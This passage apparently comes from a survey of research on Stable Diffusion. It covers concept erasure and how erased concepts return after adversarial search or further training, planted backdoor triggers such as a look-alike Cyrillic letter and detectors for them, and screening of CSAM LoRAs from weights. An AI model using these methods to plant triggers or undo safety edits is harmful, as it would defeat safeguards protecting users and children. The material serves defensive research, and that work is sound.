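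The filter also changed how the models drew other things. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at drawing a playground, probably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces include children. The model trained on filtered CC3M was no worse at this, as more than half the pictures in CC3M contain no people. Both filtered models drew older women for "mother". The LAION-Face model drew "woman" as reliably as before, but more often as a painting or in another stylised form. A standard measure of image quality detected almost none of these changes.

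Choosing a detector with fewer false alarms removed the age shift for "mother" on LAION-Face, but it made playgrounds harder to generate on CC3M. Some side effects are probably unavoidable, because pictures of children often also show mothers or playgrounds.

Glasses are a much simpler addition than sexual conduct, and most of the test pictures showed faces, so the experiment is not a basis for estimating how many attempts abuse material would take. It does show that when a filter catches nine in ten children in the training data, the model can still draw people who look under 18.

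### What a missing concept looks like

Removing a concept completely can work, at least until someone trains the model further. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image generator whose developers removed pictures of people from its training data. Afterwards the developers couldn't get it to draw a person, which also made it far less useful than any commercial model.

The team chose Sprigatito as a concept that was certainly missing, because this Pokémon appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was finished. They tried its name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model could draw it, and in 87 of 100 attempts drew it wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped, but a meaningless scramble of the letters worked almost as well, with 85 successes.

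This experiment makes the return of an erased concept harder to interpret. The model learned Sprigatito without any prior knowledge of it, so a concept that comes back after training on pictures of it may not have been in the weights beforehand. Failing to get a concept from a model also doesn't prove that the training data lacked it. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that image generators including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 produce some ordinary things, such as bird feeders and DVDs, far less often than they appear in natural pictures.

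### Why two concepts can combine without a shared example

A model that has learned about dogs and about spacesuits can often draw a dog in a spacesuit without having seen one. Suppose $a$ is "contains a dog" and $b$ is "contains a spacesuit". If a viewer can judge each property from the picture without knowing the other, the probabilities multiply:

$$p(a,b \mid z) = p(a \mid z)\,p(b \mid z)$$

A denoiser's noise estimate follows the slope of the logarithm of a probability, and logarithms turn products into sums. The estimate for both properties is therefore roughly

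$$\epsilon(a,b) \approx \epsilon(\varnothing) + [\epsilon(a) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] + [\epsilon(b) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

where $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ is the estimate without a prompt. If one number in the estimate is 0.1 without a prompt, 0.4 for a dog and 0.3 for a spacesuit, the estimate for both is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6$. Neither bracket requires a picture that shows the two together.

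Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers also add up contributions from the prompt's tokens, though the model doesn't compute this sum explicitly. The approximation is poor when the concepts affect each other's appearance. For example, a spacesuit for a dog needs a different shape than one for a person. A strong association can also make a combination fail, as with the green bear that came out black.

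El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, found that text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 can be taken apart and recombined in a similar way. They trained a small network to rebuild the vectors for about 1,500 prompts from separate blocks for attributes such as hair colour, eye colour and place. For some scenes, the network's training prompts included dark-haired people with blue eyes but no blond people with blue eyes. When they swapped the hair block, the hair changed colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, though other details sometimes changed too. Stable Diffusion's own training data surely included blond people with blue eyes, so the experiment shows that its text vectors have separable parts, but not that it can draw an unfamiliar combination. Sprigatito in glasses is better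 evidence that it can, since few of the pictures used to teach it the character are likely to have included glasses.

Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a filter against child sexual abuse material has to remove at least one of the two concepts that material combines, children or sexual conduct. They chose to remove children because that term is easier to define.

### Two early ways of editing the weights

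Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers try to erase concepts from a finished one. Two early methods are still standard points of comparison. Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\epsilon_0$, and trains a second copy until its prediction for the unwanted concept $c$ matches the target

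$$\epsilon_0(z_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t)\big]$$

The bracket is what the concept's name adds to the original prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name as the prompt, the bracket is 0.3, and with $\eta = 1$ the target is −0.1. After training on this target, the name pushes the picture away from the concept. With $\eta = 0$ the target would be 0.2, so the name would have no effect.

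Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, needs no gradual training. It changes only the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For each such matrix $W_0$, it looks for a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert W c_i - W_0 r_i\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert W p_j - W_0 p_j\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to erase, $r_i$ is the vector of a harmless replacement, and the $p_j$ are vectors whose treatment should stay the same. A celebrity's name might get "a person" as its replacement. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

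$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_i r_i c_i^T + \sum_j p_j p_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \sum_j p_j p_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose each text vector has two numbers, with the erased name at $(1, 0)$ and a protected word at $(0, 1)$. The new matrix gives the erased name the output that its replacement had before, and leaves the protected word's output unchanged. For a phrase with the vector $(0.2, 1)$, the edit changes only the small contribution from the 0.2. If the denoiser draws the celebrity for that phrase regardless of that contribution, the edit will hardly affect the image.

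Both methods change how the denoiser responds to particular text. Neither formula requires the network to lose the ability to draw the concept, and UCE leaves every weight outside cross-attention unchanged.

### Whether erasure deletes the concept

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between avoidance, where an erasure method might steer the model away from a concept it could still draw, and destruction, where the method might make pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. They used seven methods to erase ten objects, such as a church and a parachute, and the styles of three artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasing each concept, they tested the model with the ordinary prompt, with inputs found by an automatic search, and with pictures that the original model started and the edited model finished. They used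 a classifier to check the results for the erased concept.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Inputs found by search | Finishing a picture started by the original | Unrelated concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 per cent | 71.2 per cent | 42.7 per cent | 75.0 per cent |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 per cent | 65.9 per cent | 37.8 per cent | 71.3 per cent |
| RECE | 4.0 per cent | 58.2 per cent | 36.5 per cent | 71.7 per cent |
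| ESD, wider retraining | 1.0 per cent | 31.8 per cent | 32.5 per cent | 70.4 per cent |
| STEREO | 0.0 per cent | 6.3 per cent | 3.2 per cent | 52.8 per cent |
| Task vector | 2.2 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 60.4 per cent |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 52.2 per cent |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with the ordinary prompt, but the search still finds the concept most of the time after UCE. It almost never does after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise added to pictures of the concept.

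Other factors may partly explain the results in the two right-hand columns. The original model had completed 5 of the 50 steps before the edited model took over, and other experiments on version 1.4 found that the layout is partly readable by then. An edited model might therefore finish a church partly because the original had already laid one out. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's drawings of unrelated things, so its resistance to the search may be partly due to general damage. Across the methods, Lu and colleagues find that those that resist recovery best tend to harm other concepts most.

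They also tracked what replaced the concept as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and the task vector method, the model tended to settle on one related concept, while with ESD its pictures became more varied. This fits their distinction, because a model that still follows the prompt but can no longer draw the object should draw the closest thing it can. But the methods don't fit these categories perfectly, since after the task vector method erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably.

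Negative prompts provide another sign of avoidance. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that negative prompts against harmful content stop working on models retrained to forget it, although the models can still produce it. The retraining seems to have cut the link between the word and the pictures, so the word can no longer be used to produce the content or to suppress it.

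An erased concept can return without any special input. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that a prompt that seems safe with one seed, which sets the random starting noise, may bring the concept back with another. Testing an erased model with only a few seeds can easily make the erasure look more effective than it is.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that an erased concept can remain in the weights. The researchers used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities, a film character, three kinds of object or several kinds of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They then trained each model further on other things of the same kind, such as pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of version 1.4's pictures that showed the erased concept before and after this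 further training, for five of the methods.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14, 95 per cent | 19, 99 per cent | 55, 84 per cent |
| EraseDiff | 0, 69 per cent | 0, 100 per cent | 32, 88 per cent |
| SHS | 8, 89 per cent | 40, 100 per cent | 40, 85 per cent |
| MACE | 4, 39 per cent | 5, 3 per cent | 28, 32 per cent |
| UCE | 0, 0 per cent | 2, 3 per cent | 65, 67 per cent |

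The celebrity results are the most informative, because a model can't learn what a particular actor looks like from pictures of other famous people. If a face detector then recognises that actor in most of the pictures the model generates, the model must have kept the information about the face. The Sprigatito objection doesn't apply here, because the new pictures left out the erased person. The results for objects and violence are less clear, since pictures of other things may contain parts of them.

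UCE seems to be an exception. The celebrity faces it removed, which were nearly all of them, did not return, but it had removed so little unsafe content that hardly any could return. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that this kind of edit suits concepts that depend on particular words, such as a person's name, and that unsafe content is more abstract. Even the stable results for celebrities don't show that UCE deleted their faces from the model. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a search could find more of the removed concepts after UCE than after any other method.

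The team also analysed a simplified, linear denoiser. They assumed that the erasure had set the weights to zero in every direction belonging to the concept, then examined the effect of further training. The concept starts to return whenever this training changes the weights in a direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to the erased ones. For example, if the erased direction is $(1, 0)$ and training moves the weights by 5 along $(0.1, 0.995)$, they move by 0.5 in the erased direction. With millions of weights, an exactly perpendicular change is unlikely, so some recovery can happen in this simplified model even after a perfect erasure. That may explain part of the effect for broad categories like vehicles, but overlap between directions in a linear model can't explain how a network would reconstruct an individual's face.

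Other studies have found similar effects with harmful content. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone various safety edits and trained them further on strictly harmless pictures. Many became less safe, though the quality of their pictures stayed high. The tests cover nudity, violence, weapons and blood. Most use version 1.5, but the same kind of failure appeared in XL and version 3, so it isn't limited to the old U-Net models. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a partial reversal in version 1.4 and in FLUX. Of 43 pictures from the edited FLUX model that people had labelled safe, 12 moved to another category after further training. The sample is small, and some of the 12 may not have become unsafe.

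### Replacing the layer that carries the prompt

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, developed an erasure method for newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX. These models have a narrow layer that passes information from the text encoder to the image generator. The team replaced this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The transcoder represents the text with a few active features. To erase a concept, the team found the features that words for the concept activate and changed those features' output to match what the layer produces for an empty prompt.

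In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the transcoder kept an unwanted object out of 68.0 per cent of pictures, and a classifier still recognised 93.0 per cent of the other objects. UCE kept the unwanted object out of more pictures, 84.5 per cent, but the classifier recognised only 82.2 per cent of the others. In FLUX, the transcoder reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 605 to 153. The success rate of prompts designed to get around safeguards fell from 58 to 25 per cent in version 3.5.

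Kumar and colleagues stress that their edit is part of the model, not an extra module that users can detach. But like the earlier changes to the prompt's vectors, it leaves the image generator unchanged. The results show how much of the concept enters through this layer. The 153 remaining detections might mean that the team missed some features, since many I2P prompts don't mention nudity directly, or that the generator adds nudity the text didn't request.

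### How widely a concept is spread

As with memorised photographs, these failures would look the same whether a concept is spread throughout the network or depends on a small group of weights that the edits missed.

The damage to unrelated concepts is better evidence of spread, because it suggests that concepts share weights. A church and a town hall both have walls, windows and roofs, so training a model to draw one badly will probably affect how it draws the other. But gradient ascent is a crude method, and a more precise one might do less damage.

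Some erasures may fail because of how researchers did them. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that methods aimed at a single keyword overfit to that word, and tries to fix this by training on many varied prompts for the concept. Researchers may also edit the wrong layer. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that in video generators, different concepts are easiest to separate at different depths of the text encoder, and that erasing at the wrong depth works poorly. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that in SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of XL, the features for nudity are most active in one cross-attention block, although it describes concepts as distributed over several.

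The answer probably also depends on the concept. Blocking a person's name can work well to keep a model from generating their face, until someone finds another way to produce it. Violence is harder to remove because it has no single name, and a model can generate it by combining people, weapons, blood and poses. Deleting all of those would ruin the model because it needs them for other pictures.

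A fairer test of whether erasure deletes a concept would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could train one model without the concept, erase it from a matching model that had learned it, and then give both the same further training. If the erased model recovered the concept much faster than the other model learned it, its weights must have kept something that the other model never had. Creţu and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data that are close to such a pair, though their filter left some pictures of children in the data.

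## Triggers and harmful specialisations added after training

Anyone who can edit Stable Diffusion's weights to remove a concept can also edit them to add one. Altered copies circulate alongside the official releases, so a concept in a downloaded copy may come from the developers' training or from someone who changed the weights later. If $W$ is the official weights and $W'$ is the downloaded ones, the difference

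$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

contains everything that was added. A LoRA makes this separation easy because its file contains only $\Delta W$. Abilities are harder to separate than weights, however. The people who taught version 1.4 to draw Sprigatito added the character, but the model already knew about glasses.

### One character that changes the picture

In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by altering only its text encoder. The altered model still drew boats on a lake when prompted for them, but replacing a Latin "o" in the prompt with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same made it draw the singer Rick Astley. Other triggers kept the scene and added something, such as a black-and-white style. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to force pornographic or violent pictures,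 or to strengthen a stereotype so subtly that users don't notice.

Prompts without a trigger gave little sign of the change. Even with 32 triggers planted, the encoder did only slightly worse on a standard test of matching pictures with labels. The team also put the same encoder into a search engine for LAION-5B, where adding a trigger character to a query brought up pictures close to the planted description. An altered part of Stable Diffusion therefore misled a user without generating an image.

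Earlier work, which Struppek and colleagues built on, found that a single non-Latin character in a prompt can bias the pictures that unmodified models produce, presumably because of associations learned in ordinary training. So a picture that changes with one letter doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. Comparing the model with a clean copy would tell the two cases apart.

### What triggers do to the activations

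Other researchers have planted triggers in the denoiser or in a LoRA, and several groups have looked for the traces they leave. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, examined the cross-attention maps of altered copies of version 1.4. In an ordinary prompt, the map for each word has its own shape, because "boat" and "lake" affect different parts of the picture. In prompts with a trigger, the maps for all the words looked much alike. The team suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture. They measured the variety of the maps as

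$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M}\rVert_2$$

where $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, averaged over the denoising steps, $\bar{M}$ is the average of all the maps and $L$ is the number of tokens. If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero. The software flagged any prompt that scored below 2.5.

The team tested this on 3,000 prompts with triggers and 3,000 without. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered prompts that the software caught with the share of flagged prompts that had a trigger. The score was 95.0 per cent for triggers in the text encoder but 78.0 per cent for triggers in the denoiser. A second method, which compares the shapes of the maps in more detail, scored 90.8 and 86.9 per cent respectively.

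Once the team located a trigger, they could usually disable it. Editing the text encoder reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the planted content from 97 to 1 per cent, and the pictures again resembled what the prompt described. UCE, the one-step edit to cross-attention, reduced the share to 20 per cent, but most of the resulting pictures did not look like normal ones.

*BackdoorDM* (2025), a collection of standard tests for backdoors, found that the attention maps stayed distinct when a trigger replaced only one object in the scene. The clue in those cases was a mismatch between word and shape, such as a map for "dog" that might follow the outline of a cat. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracked attention over time and found that it developed differently at the end-of-text marker when the prompt contained a trigger.

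Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbed the attention and measured the reaction. They multiplied the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$, between 0.2 and 20, and computed how far this changed a layer's output:

$$D(\lambda) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)V,\; \mathrm{softmax}(S)V\big)$$

Here $S$ holds the usual attention scores, $V$ holds the values, and MSE is the average squared difference. A small $\lambda$ spreads attention more evenly over the words, while a large one concentrates it on the highest-scoring word. Prompts with triggers produced different reactions from ordinary prompts, but the direction of the difference depended on the trigger. The detector therefore learns the normal range of reactions from ordinary prompts and flags anything outside it. The table compares its AUROC on version 1.4 with those of the two earlier methods.

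| How the trigger was planted | Wang and colleagues, variety of maps | Wang and colleagues, shapes of maps | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character, text encoder | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Extra training of the denoiser | 0.733 | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| Manipulated training data | 0.723 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Edited cross-attention weights | 0.363 | 0.450 | 0.834 |
| Sentence structure, text encoder | 0.409 | 0.055 | 0.929 |

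The 0.055 is far worse than guessing because, when the trigger was a sentence structure, the maps clearly differed, but in the opposite direction from the one the method tests for. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have no reason to reverse the test. For this trigger, the newest method ranked the prompts well, but its cut-off was so badly placed that it classified only 64.9 per cent of them correctly.

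*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents another detector that learns only from ordinary prompts. It uses a small network to predict how the attention, the latent and the estimated noise change from one denoising step to the next, and flags prompts for which the predictions are poor. On version 1.5, it classified between 96.8 and 99 per cent of prompts correctly for five kinds of trigger. On version 3.5, where the researchers tried only a trigger in the text encoder, it classified 91.2 per cent correctly. They didn't test the sentence-structure trigger that had caused problems for the other detectors.

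These scores depend heavily on the test set-up. The method from *T2IShield* had an AUROC of 0.858 for edited cross-attention weights in the September study, but neither of its variants scored above 0.450 in the April study. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts.

### Whether triggers exist outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a trigger in an official Stable Diffusion release. The researchers planted every trigger they tested. The releases could still contain triggers, because most of the detectors examine one prompt at a time and can't detect a trigger that nobody has typed.

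Evidence about backdoors in shared LoRAs is limited. The UK AI Security Institute's survey in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* found detailed training records for 13,224 LoRAs, about a fifth of its sample. Only 22 of these combined a rare trigger word with training meant to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, as one would expect from a simple backdoor. These 22 may be innocent, since DreamBooth uses the same combination to teach a model what a particular pet looks like. But uploaders control the records and can leave things out.

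### Screening a LoRA without making a picture

The maker of a harmful LoRA can train it on abusive pictures and describe it as something else, without needing a hidden trigger. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that sharing platforms still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images. Moderators could check most LoRAs by generating pictures with them, but they can't legally do this for suspected CSAM.

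In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, published a way round this problem called Gaussian probing. They attach the LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the activations at chosen layers, starting with the one that gives h-space. They then average the activations:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\,\nu_j)$$

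In this formula, $\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ grids of random noise (the "probes"), and $H^{(t)}$ holds the layer's activations at step $t$ of $T$. Suppose a layer has two activations, and there are two probes and two steps. If the activations over the two steps are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$ for the first probe and $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$ for the second, the probe averages are $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$, and $\Phi$ is their average, $(2.5, 1)$. Averaging tends to cancel effects specific to one noise grid while preserving any shift that the LoRA causes every time.

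A linear classifier then uses these numbers to score each class (ordinary, adult or CSAM) and picks the one with the highest score. The software never decodes a latent into an image. Suriyakumar says in MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that the team also never runs the model to the end. They decided against a more powerful variant that would adjust the noise to improve the classifier, because it might drift towards generating the illegal material.

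### Whether the classifier detects content

The team first tested the method on legal material. For each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and FLUX.1-dev, they trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as a shortcut, and recorded activations for 1,024 probes over 30 steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier made almost no mistakes when the LoRAs it was tested on had been made from the same picture collections as those it was trained on.

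A harder test used LoRAs from one ordinary and one adult collection that had been left out of training. Gaussian probing still did well, but on version 1.5 and FLUX a classifier given compressed copies of the LoRA's weights did better. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that a LoRA's collection could be identified from its weights, so they trained classifiers to tell pairs of collections apart. On version 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing was close to guessing when both collections were ordinary or both were adult, but accurate when there was one of each. Classifiers using the weights could distinguish nearly any pair. This is good evidence that Gaussian probing responds mainly to sexual content on these two models. On XL, it seemed to respond to both the content and the collection.

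The weight-rescaling test checked for another shortcut, telling adult LoRAs from ordinary ones by the size of their weight changes. It used 493 ordinary and 525 adult LoRAs for XL from Civitai. The makers of the adult LoRAs had typically used settings that produce larger changes, and a classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given the compressed weights. The team trained the weight-based classifier and one based on Gaussian probing on the original files, then tested both on copies in which every layer's change had the same size. AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for the weight-based classifier and rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing.

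So Gaussian probing doesn't depend on this particular shortcut. But the test covered only adult content and only XL, so it doesn't show how the CSAM classifiers would respond to deliberately disguised LoRAs. Rescaling the layers separately can also change what a LoRA does, so the altered files may not represent a disguised LoRA that still works.

### Results on real CSAM LoRAs

The main test used LoRAs that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies held these files, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. The researchers don't disclose where the files came from or how they were verified. They compared these LoRAs with about 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult LoRAs from Civitai, using 512 probes for the two Stable Diffusion models but only 4 for FLUX because of its size and the security restrictions. They tested each LoRA with a classifier that had not been trained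 on it.

| Base model | CSAM LoRAs detected | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM | Adult LoRAs flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | Under 1 per cent | About 2 to 4 per cent |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 of 34 | Under 1 per cent | About 2 to 4 per cent |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 4.21 per cent | 1.90 per cent |

The weight-based classifier did much worse on the CSAM files, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, because it had too few training examples for so many input values. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of the flagged adult LoRAs may not be false positives, since their makers may have included abuse material in the training pictures. They recommend inspecting these LoRAs.

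Detecting all 18 files is limited evidence, because a method that caught 85 per cent of such LoRAs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching every file in a random sample of that size. A method that caught 96 per cent would have about the same chance of catching all 74 FLUX files. The researchers warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use, and describe them as evidence that the classes can be separated under the current data conditions.

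The CSAM files also came from different sources than the Civitai files. If a few offenders made most of the CSAM files, the classifier could have learned to recognise those offenders' habits. The controlled study makes this less likely for version 1.5 and FLUX than for XL, but outsiders can't check while the team keeps the details secret, which it has good reasons to do.

### How many alarms would be false

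Harmful LoRAs are probably a small minority of uploads, and this greatly affects what an alarm means. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 files, of which 100 are harmful, with a method that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise

$$0.01 \times 99{,}900 = 999$$

false alarms. Of the 1,099 flagged files, only about 9 per cent would be harmful. At the rate of 4.21 per cent measured for ordinary FLUX LoRAs, there would be about 4,206 false alarms, and about 2 per cent of the flagged files would be harmful.

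The screening would still be useful, since staff would examine 1,099 files instead of 100,000. But its results wouldn't be enough to justify accusing an uploader or deleting a file automatically. To check the flagged files without generating pictures, staff would have to rely on the description, the sample images, the uploader's history and perhaps a second screening method.

### Reading the weights alone

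The UK AI Security Institute has tested such a second method, which doesn't run the model at all. It assumes that the main change a LoRA makes to a weight matrix is roughly

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^T, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^T x)\,w$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $a$ is the cue that activates the change, $w$ is the direction the change adds to the output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. With $\gamma = 2$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the input $(3, 5)$ matches the cue with a strength of 3, so the LoRA adds $(0, 6)$. A different trigger word would change $a$, but to produce the same subject the LoRA would still have to add something like $w$. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of $w$ from $\Delta W$, and a simple classifier reads these directions from all the cross-attention layers.

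To avoid using harmful LoRAs, the team trained 300 lawful substitutes for version 1.5 on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, while Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same kind of task. On a wider set of 957 LoRAs covering seven subjects, Gaussian probing was slightly better, at 0.986 to the classifier's 0.976. Combining the two methods raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995, which suggests that they pick up partly different information.

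In the wider test, the pictures for each subject came from a separate collection, which is the weakness Suriyakumar and colleagues warned about. To check its effect, the Institute's team trained a detector on LoRAs of birds from one collection and tested it on birds from another. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when they pooled the collections. The detector can therefore identify the subject from the weights, but part of the original score probably came from recognising the collection.

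The team also tested the method on 60 LoRAs they had made, which had learned a person's apparent age only in connection with a trigger word. The classifier recovered the hidden age group with an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not the 0.33 that *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* uses as its chance level, so the result is less impressive than the paper's comparison suggests. For the hidden child group alone, the AUROC was 0.96. An inspector might therefore learn something about what a LoRA hides without knowing its trigger.

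None of these LoRAs combined children with sexual content. A detector trained only on age could flag a LoRA made from family photographs as readily as an abusive one, so a platform would need separate evidence of sexual content before treating a flagged file as suspected CSAM.

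## Claims that the model contains something more than image concepts

Some people have claimed that image generators also contain hidden things that nobody deliberately put there, such as a recurring character or a private language. The best-known claims are about DALL-E 2 and a generator that the person making the claim declined to name, but researchers have tested a related idea on Stable Diffusion.

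### Loab

In September 2022 the artist Steph Swanson, who posts online as Supercomposite, published a series of generated pictures of a sad-looking woman with red cheeks and dark eyes. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) describes how Swanson arrived at them. Swanson began with the prompt "Brando::-1", using the negative weight to request a picture as unlike Marlon Brando as possible. The generator produced a sort of logo, with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then gave a description of the logo a negative weight, to see whether the opposite of the opposite would be Brando, and got the woman instead. The woman's name, Loab, comes from a word in one of the images, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022).

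The first pictures were only slightly eerie. Swanson fed them back into the generator without any text, along with other pictures, such as one of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels. Some of the results were extremely gory. Swanson reported that almost all the results still contained a recognisable Loab, even after many rounds of recombination.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Swanson never revealed which generator produced Loab. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Swanson didn't want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with it. The generator probably wasn't Stable Diffusion, which came out some months after Swanson first found Loab in April 2022. Swanson later reported that a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts pictures as prompts reproduced Loab very consistently. But that version worked from pictures of her, so this doesn't show that the model already contained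 her.

The journalist Max Read offered ordinary explanations the same week. If someone keeps combining a picture of a creepy-looking woman with other pictures, parts of the woman will probably persist. This accounts for most of the apparent haunting, since each round feeds her features back into the generator. Read also noticed that many of the unsettling pictures in Swanson's thread show figures who don't look much like Loab. According to The Premier Daily, Swanson told CNET that the story was a "creepypasta", an internet horror story, "since I embellished the creepiness", but maintained that the thread described the process accurately.

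The remaining question is why a negative weight led to Loab at all. In Dazed's *Loab, the horrifying cryptid haunting AI latent space*, Swanson compares what the model has learned to a map on which related ideas lie close together. Read suggests that if developers have trained a generator to make pleasant pictures, the places furthest from an ordinary prompt will tend to be unpleasant, and gore may be nearby. He also reports Matthew Skala's argument that many starting points can share the same furthest point. On a square map, for example, the point furthest from any location is always one of the four corners, so different negative prompts could lead to the same few pictures. Skala concedes that this doesn't explain why one of those pictures should look like Loab, beyond the fact that some picture has to be there.

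These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the original generator. A fair test would put pictures of Loab and another woman through the same recombinations and keep every result. If the other woman reappeared as often, Loab's persistence would need no special explanation.

A picture that recurs without being supplied as input can have an ordinary explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the same room with a yellow chair for thousands of cycles because its training data contained many copies of that room. IFLScience's *Loab* mentions another recurring face, which users of the generator Midjourney call "Miss Journey".

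If the generator did associate Loab's face with gore, the more serious concern is prejudice. Critics quoted by Smithsonian Magazine objected that the story stigmatised disability and treated a less attractive face as horrifying. Researchers could test Stable Diffusion for this association, as they have for occupations and gender, by using neutral prompts to generate pictures of older people or people with skin conditions and counting how many are violent.

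### Invented words

Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had developed its own vocabulary. They could only send it prompts and look at the pictures. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling, so the subtitles came out as gibberish, which they then used as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another phrase produced bugs and other pests about half the time, and mostly other animals otherwise. When they joined the bird phrase and the pest phrase with "eating", some pictures showed birds eating bugs.

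Critics accepted that the bird phrase worked but doubted that it belonged to a language. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, found that the phrase returned birds every time, according to IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*. Other phrases changed their apparent meaning when he added words such as "3D render". Daras and Dimakis had asked for two whales talking about food and got a caption that produced seafood when used as a prompt. When Hilton repeated the experiment, he got the caption "Evve waeles", which he took to be nonsense or a garbled form of "whales". Bach (2022) also called the link between the captions and the effective phrases spurious, because the captions come out differently every time.

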